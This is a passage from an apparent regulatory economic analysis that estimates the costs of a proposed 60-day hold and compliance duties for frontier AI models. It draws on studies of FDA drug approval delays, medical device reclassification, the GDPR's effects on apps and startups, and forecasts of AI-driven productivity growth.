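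The prospect of a long wait can also persuade a company not to develop a drug at all. Patients then lose all of the drug's benefits, rather than the one year of benefits they lose when a finished drug arrives a year late.

### The 1962 amendments and the "drug lag"

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA blocked it within 180 days. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over testing plans (Philipson and Sun, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, 2007).

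The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of these amendments in 1973. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single new compound) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the relationship between drug sales and new drugs before the amendments to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without them, and he attributed the shortfall to the law. He then used sales to estimate the surplus buyers lost.

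According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and found no drop in the share of ineffective drugs. That is about $12 million to $15 million, in dollars of the time, for each of the 26 drugs missing every year. The profile also reports that he still found a net loss when he assumed that two years of extra testing would prevent a disaster like thalidomide.

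McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). An essay from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that such work got from policy experts. The study has two weaknesses. Comparing the years before and after 1962 cannot separate the law's effects from those of other changes, such as a shortage of promising compounds or greater caution among companies after thalidomide. Also, sales measure a drug's value only if doctors can tell which drugs work, and supporters of the law doubted that they could.

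Comparisons with Europe help with the first weakness, because European companies did not face the 1962 law at home. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found nearly four times as many available only in Britain as available only in the United States. Critics called this the "drug lag". According to another Cato Institute article, by 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

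Research costs per new drug also rose in Britain, though less steeply, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline. Delaying approval can also protect patients. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking its maker for more evidence.

### What faster reviews were worth

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for deadlines on its reviews. Philipson and Sun report that approval times fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and by 9 to 10 percent a year after it. To value the extra speed, they calculated how much more the same sales and surplus were worth when they came sooner, using 663 drugs with expected lifetime sales of $1,149 billion.

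At a 3 percent discount rate, the total gain was $18 billion to $31 billion, of which drug companies received about $11 billion. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the range to $14 billion.

The present value of sales rose by 1.31 percent, which at a 3 percent discount rate is the effect of starting sales about five months sooner. Scaling the $18 billion to $31 billion up to a full year implies that a year of delay costs $41 billion to $70 billion, or $62 million to $106 million per drug.

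This method counts only lost interest as the cost of delay, which may understate it. Suppose a drug yields $100 million of surplus a year for ten years. If a one-year delay postpones all ten years of surplus, the loss at a 3 percent discount rate is $25 million. But if a better drug will replace it on the same date with or without the delay, society loses one of the ten years entirely, and the loss is $97 million.

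Faster approval may also have caused deaths. Philipson and Sun counted about 55,600 years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the new deadlines and that later left the market. At $100,000 to $300,000 per year of life, this loss comes to $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, less than the gain from faster approval. Their assumption that the FDA would never have approved these drugs under the old system raises this estimate.

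The deaths in that count came from reports by patients, doctors and companies to the FDA, which miss many cases. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues compared patients of the California insurer Kaiser Permanente and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44 percent of those cases were fatal, the low estimate implies almost 39,000 deaths. Assuming 16 years of life lost per death, $100,000 per year of life and a 3 percent discount rate, those deaths cost about $49 billion, more than the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews.

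A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's figure as the product of a mathematical model. A slower review also might not have kept Vioxx off the market, because the decisive evidence came from a long trial that ended years after approval. Still, one bad approval can cancel the gains from hundreds of good ones, and a study covering only a few years can easily miss such an approval or give it too much weight.

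Deadlines can also cause mistakes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2012 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and serious warnings, than drugs approved at other times.

### Research that long trials discourage

Trials and FDA review of a new drug together take 6.6 to 13 years, according to Philipson and Sun, and trials account for most of that time. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams 2015) examined whether long trials lead companies to avoid some kinds of research altogether.

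They studied cancer because a trial usually has to show that a treatment helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients already survive for years. One trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while a trial for early prostate cancer took 18 years. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, so a long trial uses up most of the period in which a company can charge high prices. From 1973 to 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials in patients whose cancer had spread through the body, about 6,000 in patients with localized cancer, and fewer than 500 aimed at preventing cancer.

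Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract less research because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukemias and other blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts blood counts instead of survival as proof that a drug works. Trials for these cancers can be short even when patients live for years, and they found no shortage of research on blood cancer patients with good prospects. Their estimates imply that each extra year between invention and sale reduces research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

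They then asked how much longer patients with other cancers would have lived if their treatments had improved as much as those for blood cancers. The average loss was 1.07 years of life per patient, or about 890,000 years for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss for that one year's patients is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion.

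That figure is the strongest evidence that losses from products that are never developed can far exceed losses from late ones, but much of the loss was outside the FDA's control. The FDA can safely shorten a trial only if a quick measurement, such as a blood count, reliably predicts survival, and no such measurement existed for many cancers.

### Lighter rules for medical devices

Medical devices offer a cleaner test, because the FDA has moved some types to lighter rules while keeping similar ones under the stricter rules. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. The maker of a Class II device generally has to show that it matches one already on the market, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Class I devices mostly need only registration. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

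*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared medical devices that changed class with similar ones that did not. In the 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new products rose by 140 to 315 percent. The number of first-time companies rose by 600 percent, though only from 0.1 to 0.7 a year per device type. There was no clear change in serious injuries, but the preferred estimate points to more hospitalizations.

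The move from Class II to Class I affected innovation less, but prices for procedures that use the devices fell by 32 percent. Hospitalizations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by citing their compliance with the Class II rules. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in court.

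The safety result is less certain than the effect on innovation. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's injury database added new kinds of reports between 1991 and 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. He also doubted that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to downgrade. Rogers found that lighter rules made devices less safe until a device type was about 30 years old for moves to Class II, and 63 years old for moves to Class I.

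A count of delayed products also leaves out a benefit of testing, which is that doctors are more willing to buy a device if they know how well it works. The economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared heart stents in the United States and Europe, where stents reached the market with less testing. They concluded in 2020 that American requirements were close to optimal and that Europe would gain from more testing. Mulligan (2021), however, argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to untested ones, so delay can itself expose people to unsafe products. He also found very large net benefits from the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

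### The price of a year

| Study | What patients lose | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | Drugs never developed | $12 million to $15 million per missing drug, in dollars of the time |
| Philipson and Sun | Finished drugs that arrive late | $62 million to $106 million per drug for each year of delay |
| Budish and colleagues | Research never done | 7 to 23 percent of research investment for each year of delay |
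| Rogers | Devices never developed | About $53 million a year for each device type under stricter rules |

If an AI model were worth as much as an average drug, and the only cost of delay were interest, a 60-day hold would cost $10 million to $17 million. The example rule's 20 holds would then cost about $200 million to $350 million a year, enough to make the rule economically significant. A 60-day hold would also reduce AI research by about 1 to 4 percent if that research responded to delay as cancer research does. These assumptions may not hold, so the figures indicate only a rough scale.

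### From drugs to AI models

A 60-day hold is very short by the standards of drug approval, and the large losses in these studies come mostly from years of trials. The closest precedent for the hold is the 1938 drug law, which set a fixed period for objections. In the late 1950s, FDA reviews under that law took about seven months on average, and companies introduced more than 50 new compounds a year, then a record. A short, predictable wait is therefore compatible with rapid innovation. The larger risk for developers is that a later Congress removes the time limit, as Congress did for drugs in 1962.

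AI models also become obsolete much faster than drugs. If a model would lead the market for six months, a 60-day hold on that model alone would deprive users of a third of that time. A hold on every covered model also delays the successor, so each model still leads for six months, but users stay 60 days behind for as long as the rule lasts. Their loss then depends on how much models improve in 60 days, and it grows when progress speeds up.

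The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, so it can accept more risk for pancreatic cancer than for a mild illness. A general-purpose model might help one user look for cancer drugs and another write advertisements, and holding back its release delays both uses. Giving hospitals and laboratories early access would reduce the benefits lost to delay, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous in any laboratory with a careless or malicious employee.

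The people at risk are different too. Patients who took Vioxx hoped to benefit from it, and a dying patient may sensibly accept a drug with serious side effects. The victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack might never have used the model, so its users' willingness to take risks is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

Finally, a drug trial has known error rates because its designers choose them in advance. Nobody knows how often current tests would pass a dangerous AI model, so an agency could not fill in the first half of the expected-cost formula. If the 60 days do not help anyone find a danger or prepare for it, the hold adds the cost of delay without reducing the number of bad releases. Medical researchers have shortened some waits by finding better measurements. A long federally funded study in Framingham, Massachusetts, showed that blood pressure and cholesterol predict heart disease,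 and the FDA later accepted both as evidence in drug trials. Budish and colleagues argue that such work needs public money because every company benefits from it. The same would be true of work on a quick, reliable test for dangerous AI capabilities.

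## What European privacy law shows about the cost to new firms

Compliance costs can keep new companies from forming, much as long drug trials lead companies to abandon some research before it starts. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Since May 25, 2018, an organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU has needed a legal basis for doing so. It must also keep the data secure, document how it uses them, report breaches promptly, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that the law, which has no minimum firm size, affects more than 20 million firms.

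Economists could measure the law's effects because it began to apply on a single known date, two years after the EU passed it, and there are detailed records of apps, investments and cloud storage. They could compare European firms with American ones before and after that date. The comparison is imperfect because American firms with European customers also have to comply.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

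In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. About a third of all apps left around that time, though together they had only about 3.3 percent of the market.

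The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent, and total use of each quarter's new apps fell by 45.3 percent. The similar declines suggest that developers mostly could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so halving the number of attempts roughly halved the number of useful apps. If developers could tell, they would have dropped only the weak apps, and use would have changed little.

Janßen and colleagues then used a model of demand in which apps partly substitute for one another. Removing 47.2 percent of apps at random lowered consumer surplus by 32 percent in the long run, when all available apps came from the smaller cohorts. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by only 40 percent, which suggests that developers have a slight ability to predict which apps will succeed. Accounting for this ability reduces the estimated loss to 17.5 percent.

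The study has no control group unaffected by the law. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law had worldwide effects, but something else may have caused the apps to disappear.

In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns point to Google's own actions as an explanation for the lost apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps in its first large cleanup in ten years. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring.

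Google's cleanup could explain many of the exits, but it explains the drop in new apps less well, because entry also fell by half in Apple's store. Still, entry had begun to fall in both stores before May 2018, and a maturing market could also have reduced it. A survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 suggests that the law had a real but smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had quit.

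### Fewer venture deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals for technology startups in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell 26.1 percent relative to the United States. First funding rounds, the closest measure of new companies, fell 17.8 percent. The drop was larger for startups that sell to consumers, as one would expect from a privacy law. It was largest in the first six months, but part of it lasted into 2019, when the data end.

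Foreign investors pulled back the most. Their deals fell by 22.2 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for investors from the startup's own country. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors less often acted as lead or sole backers. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar law may explain why foreign investors pulled back more. If so, they should have begun to leave when the EU passed the law in 2016, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, the published version of the main study, found much smaller effects before 2018.

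The 26.1 percent could overstate Europe's loss, because an investor who moves money from a Berlin startup to a Boston one both lowers European investment and raises the American investment it is compared with. This is less worrying because a comparison with countries other than the United States gave a similarly large effect.

A regulatory analysis could not count the investment that startups lose as a cost in itself, because investors put the money to other uses. If $1 billion leaves startups that would have returned 12 percent a year to society and goes to projects that return 8 percent, the cost is $40 million a year.

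### Data, production costs and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from a large cloud provider to compare about 37,000 firms that used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States. Two years after Europe's privacy law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than similar American firms and did 15 percent less computing. According to the paper's model, firms behaved as if the law had raised the cost of data by 22.4 percent, with smaller increases for larger firms.

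Total production costs barely rose, because most firms spend little on data. Data made up 23 percent of the combined cost of data and computing, which therefore rose by only 3.9 percent. Data and computing are a small expense next to wages and equipment. Total costs rose by 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in the industries studied, the increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

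The estimate covers only costs that rise with output, so it omits most of the cost of fixed requirements such as a data protection officer. It also excludes multinationals. Every firm in the sample was already using the cloud well before the law took effect, so the estimate leaves out firms that never started.

Surveys report much higher compliance costs, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. These figures cannot be typical, because if 20 million firms had each spent $1.7 million, the total would have been $34 trillion, more than the EU produces in a year.

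Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared the profits and sales of companies in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those of companies in industries that sold little. They studied 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at the more exposed technology companies, while sales did not change. Across all industries there was no significant effect. The fall in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, though the data for that year are thin.

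Small companies did worse when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not when they used sales. Their data contain too few small companies to settle the question, and they do not insist that the law caused the losses. An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all industries and almost twice that for small technology companies. An agency that cited the draft would have used a figure that is not in the published paper.

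### How small costs can remove many products

| Measure | Change after the GDPR | Who is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Apps in the Google Play Store | About a third left | Mostly apps with few users |
| New apps | Down 47 percent | Products at launch |
| EU venture deals, relative to the United States | Down 26 percent | Young companies seeking money |
| Profits of exposed technology companies | Down 2.1 percent | Mostly large companies outside the EU |
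| Total production costs | Up 0.08 to 0.62 percent | Established cloud customers |

A hypothetical market shows how all of these can be true. Suppose 900 apps earn $100 a year each and 100 apps earn $100,000 each, and a privacy law costs every app $500 a year. The 900 small apps close. The market loses 90 percent of its products but less than 1 percent of its revenue, and the surviving apps spend 0.5 percent of their revenue on compliance. A study that counts products would therefore find a much larger effect than one that measures the surviving apps' costs.

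The loss to users depends mainly on whether any of the 900 would have become popular. Usage records show that most apps that close have few users, but no such records exist for apps that haven't launched, and some of those might have been hits. The case that the GDPR did great harm to app users therefore depends much more on the fall in new apps than on the better-known exit of a third of existing apps.

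### Large suppliers gained, for a while

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* likewise reports that all vendors lost business but Google lost relatively less. It also reports that websites outside the law's reach reduced their use of vendors.

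By the end of 2018, the changes had disappeared overall but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A seven-month disruption costs far less than a permanent one, so a study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have been misleading. But if websites returned to their old vendors because they no longer expected fines, some of the privacy benefit was lost too.

### Privacy, trust and redirected research

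Most of these studies measure costs and leave out what people gained. Janßen and colleagues make a rough comparison, putting the loss from missing apps at $28.74 per user a year and the value of less intrusive apps at $1.13 to $11.25. If surplus fell by 17.5 percent instead of 32 percent, the estimated loss would be about $16, and the top of the privacy range would offset about 70 percent of it. However, Janßen and colleagues have little confidence in their dollar figures for surplus, and their privacy figure covers only the permissions that apps request, not better security or the right to have data deleted.

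Companies might also gain if customers trust them more. Customers usually cannot see how a company handles personal data, so a careful company has trouble charging extra for its care. Inspections and fines give customers some reason to believe the company's promises. The GDPR evidence for this is weak. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Aridor and colleagues, who found that data became more valuable to advertisers on average after the law. That could reflect trust, or the people who refused to share their data may have been the ones advertisers valued least.

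Even a small gain in trust could pay for an AI developer's audit. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in annual sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving customers. If a credible audit raised its sales by 1 percent, it would gain $20 million a year. The low estimate for all the example rule's duties except the hold is $7.9 million. An agency should count only the part of the gain that comes from new customers, because sales taken from another American developer are largely a transfer.

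The law also redirected some research. Frey and Presidente found that patenting increased in technologies related to the GDPR, and that companies relying on European suppliers of information technology spent more on research and development. A count of missing apps omits this work, but treating all of it as a gain would ignore what the engineers who built privacy tools could have built instead.

### The French 50-employee limit

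Exempting small firms can lead some of them to avoid growing. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found that companies with just under 50 employees were less likely to innovate.

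Such companies might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the three economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports rose. Higher demand normally leads to more innovation, but the response was much weaker among companies with just under 50 employees, which would take on the extra duties if they grew.

Aghion and colleagues used a model based on these patterns to estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7 percent, about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profits would, and lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies above a certain size innovating less, and a small part comes from companies being fewer or smaller. The national figure depends heavily on the model, but the drop near the limit is visible in the data. Only incremental innovation falls, probably because a company with a breakthrough expects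 to grow far beyond 50 employees.

A $500 million revenue floor, like the one in California's SB 53, would create a similar step for AI developers. A developer that could grow from $490 million to $600 million in revenue and kept 40 cents of each extra dollar would gain $44 million a year. That is well above the low estimate of compliance costs and about half the high estimate of $86 million, though a company of this size would probably face costs closer to the low estimate. Few AI developers would stay near the floor for long while revenue is growing so fast.

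### A rule for ten large developers

An agency should not apply the GDPR percentages to the example rule, which covers only ten developers. Startups it doesn't cover would file no reports and pay no auditors, so they would have no direct costs. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms from privacy laws based on size, and a high threshold for AI models has much the same effect.

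Startups could still pay indirectly through higher model prices. Frey and Presidente found that companies importing information technology from the EU lost profits after the GDPR, which they interpret as suppliers passing on their costs. The amounts would be small for AI. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue passed on the full $86 million, its prices would rise by 0.17 percent. A startup spending $1 million a year on its models would then pay about $1,700 more, which could easily be less than it would lose by waiting 60 days for a better model.

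Customers might also expect small developers to follow a rule that does not apply to them, just as some websites that the GDPR did not cover changed their behavior. A bank that receives an audit report from every large AI supplier may ask a startup for one too. But exempt developers would have lower costs than their largest competitors, an advantage that small web vendors did not have under the GDPR.

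The effect on investors is harder to predict. They hope a startup will grow large, which would bring it under the rule, and they may worry that Congress will later lower the threshold. The 26.1 percent fall in European deals followed a law that applied to the startups themselves, so an agency could use that figure as an extreme case in a sensitivity test but not as its main estimate.

The EU's AI Act should eventually provide closer evidence. Its duties for general-purpose models began applying in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Jia and colleagues had about a year and a half of post-GDPR data, so a comparable study of the AI Act is only now becoming feasible. The well-known 17 percent figure is a forecast of compliance costs and does not measure how many companies started up or attracted investors. Separating the Act's effect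 from the AI boom will be difficult, particularly because the boom has been strongest in the United States, the obvious comparison group.

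## A 60-day hold on new models: the cost in economic growth

The example rule's 60-day hold would affect every user of AI, including startups exempt from the rule, because better models would reach them two months late. The hold probably costs more than the rule's other four duties combined. An analyst can estimate the loss to the whole economy from four numbers, two of which are very uncertain.

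### The formula

Yearly output lost ≈ length of the delay in years × yearly growth due to AI × national output × share of that growth that needs the newest models

Sixty days is 0.164 years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, projects federal spending of $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 23.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). This implies a GDP of about $32 trillion.

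If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, it raises output by $32 billion in the first year, $64 billion in the second, and so on. If every gain arrives 60 days late, the economy is missing the most recent 60 days of gains, worth $5.3 billion a year, for as long as the rule lasts. The present value of that loss over ten years is $45 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $37 billion at 7 percent.

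The $5.3 billion covers all 20 holds in a year. Multiplying it by 20 would overstate the cost, because the formula already includes a delay to every developer's models.

The last number in the formula, the share of growth that depends on the newest models, is the hardest to estimate. Setting it to one gives an upper limit on the cost for any growth estimate and lets an analyst compare those estimates before debating the share.

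### Counting tasks

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth start by estimating what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, how much it saves on each, and how many firms will find it worth using.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by their share of wages. About 23 percent of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27 percent. Labor is a little over half of a task's total cost, so the saving on that total is about 14.4 percent.

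Gain in productivity over ten years = 4.6 percent × 14.4 percent = 0.66 percent

That is about 0.07 points a year. The method is simple, but each input is easy to dispute. If firms automated all the exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, the gain would be 0.29 points a year. If the savings per task also doubled, it would be 0.57 points. The experiments tested AI tools from early 2023 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since.

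Goldman Sachs had already published a much higher forecast in 2023. Its economists expected AI to be able to do about a quarter of all work, and generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years after wide adoption. They applied nothing like Acemoglu's 23 percent filter, and they assumed that most workers whose tasks were automated would find other productive work. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they still cover much of the range that people quote.

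Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation in 2024 using other published values for each input. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also made estimates based on earlier waves of technology. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the spread of computers around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in the 1920s. This method avoids guessing about tasks, but it assumes that AI will affect growth as those technologies did.

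In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. The boost to annual growth would peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. After that, most firms that can use AI would already be using it, and growth would return nearly to its old rate. A hold would therefore cost more in 2032 than in 2027 or 2045.

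Anthropic based its estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude. In November 2025 it had Claude judge how long each task would have taken without AI, and Claude put the average time saved at about 80 percent. Anthropic extended this to the whole economy, assuming firms would take ten years to adopt the technology, and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. In January 2026 it lowered the figure to about 1 point to allow for tasks that Claude got wrong. The estimate may still be too high, because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well and may spend time checking the results outside the conversation.

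### What official forecasters assume

CBO's forecast assumes AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to AEI, a think tank. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director quoted in Columbia Gorge News, said he would assume a bigger boost if he were writing the forecast today, but added, "I don't think anybody can know".

The evidence so far fits a low estimate better than a high one. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on national productivity appears small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

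Jason Furman, who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is more optimistic. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that he expects labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year, but not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, and that some of the others are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it and have seen few results yet. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that he saw no AI miracle in the productivity data.

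Growth is slow today but could speed up later. An agency that assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth starting in the rule's first year would still have to explain why the gains had not yet appeared.

### When AI speeds up research

Task-based estimates mostly leave out the possibility that AI will speed up research. AI that designs better chips, medicines and AI models could raise growth for much longer than AI that drafts emails.

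The models that predict explosive growth start from this possibility. In ordinary growth models, new ideas make workers more productive, but the number of researchers grows slowly. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers grows as fast as companies can build and run computers. Better ideas then produce more output, which pays for more computers, which produce more ideas. In the simplest version, progress speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down unless companies keep adding computers.

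Tom Davidson examined this argument in 2021 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

The main objection is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up growth. If a project takes ten hours and AI eliminates nine of them, the team can finish at most ten times as many projects, however capable the AI becomes. Drug trials still take years, and builders still have to pour concrete. Robots might remove some of these bottlenecks, but the factories to make them also take time to build.

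Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could greatly accelerate economic growth. In the same essay, he argued for slowing down improvements in AI models, so a person can believe that delay would sacrifice a lot of growth and still favor some delay.

### From $4 billion to more than $1 trillion

The table shows the formula's result for each estimate, assuming a full 60-day delay and that all of the growth requires the newest models (a share of one).

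| Source of the growth estimate | Yearly growth due to AI | Output lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | $3.7 billion |
| CBO | 0.1 points | $5.3 billion |
| Penn Wharton, at the 2032 peak | 0.2 points | $11 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 points | $36 billion |
| Furman, if AI causes the whole increase | 1 point | $53 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | $79 billion |
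| Anthropic, before allowing for errors | 1.8 points | $95 billion |
| Explosive growth of 30 percent a year | About 28 points | More than $1 trillion |

Acemoglu's figure comes to about $184 million per hold, or $3 million a day, well above the $833,000 a day that would trigger a formal analysis of uncertainty.

Economists could check only the largest of these losses against the national accounts. The $5.3 billion loss is 0.016 percent of output. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. That range is 34 times as wide as CBO's estimate of AI's yearly effect on growth.

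### Output is not surplus

A regulatory analysis should count lost surplus, but GDP measures output. When a company buys more chips and hires more people to run them, GDP rises by the full value of what they produce. The chips and the people had other uses, so society gains only the amount by which that value exceeds what they would have produced elsewhere.

Some of the estimates come closer to measuring surplus than others. RAND, a research organization, divides growth in labor productivity (output per hour worked) into three parts: better-skilled workers, more equipment per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is the best of these measures for a cost estimate because it covers what the economy gains from the same labor and equipment. Acemoglu and CBO report it, while Goldman Sachs and Furman report labor productivity, which also includes gains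 from added equipment that someone has to pay for.

As a rough conversion, an analyst can multiply labor productivity growth by labor's share of income, about 60 percent. Goldman's 1.5 points become 0.9 points, and the yearly loss falls from $79 billion to $47 billion.

GDP can also understate consumer surplus. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 to them, GDP counts the $20 and misses the other $80, and many people pay nothing. An agency could add an estimate of what users would be willing to pay, but that estimate should exclude their gains at work, which the productivity figures already cover.

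*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. It measures the cost of more safety work by the value of the services that customers lose, rather than by GDP. This measure is close to surplus, and the model also includes a choice that GDP estimates leave out, which is whether the computing power for safety work comes from customers or from research on stronger models. Taking it from customers reduces service now but keeps stronger models on schedule, while taking it from research on those models preserves current service but delays them. Which option costs less depends on how much better the later services would be.

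### Days that would have passed anyway

Under the example rule, the 60-day hold begins when testing ends. Developers rarely release a model immediately after testing, because they first write documentation, set up servers and try the model out with selected customers. If that work would take 20 days without the rule, the hold delays release by only 40 days and costs a third less than a full 60-day delay.

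Developers would also adapt. A company could start the 60-day hold by declaring its required tests complete, then run optional tests while it waits. Customers could use the time to prepare, especially large firms that take months to approve new software. If the documentation were already published, the hold might delay use by only a few weeks at a bank that takes six months to adopt any new model.

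The rule could itself allow some use during the hold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a policy that gives defenders, such as security teams, access before the public. Its welfare formula includes the benefits during the waiting period and a separate delay cost equal to the cost per year times the length of the wait. For a short wait, the lost benefits are roughly:

Length of the wait × (yearly benefits after full release − yearly benefits during the wait)

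If early users capture 30 percent of a model's benefits, the wait costs 30 percent less by this measure. An agency that used both terms would have to avoid counting the same lost benefits again in the separate delay cost.

### How much growth needs the newest model

Older models stay on sale during a hold, which probably reduces the cost more than anything else. A firm that has never used AI can start with last year's model. Furman argues that the economy uses only a small part of what existing models can do, so AI would keep raising productivity even if developers never improved them.

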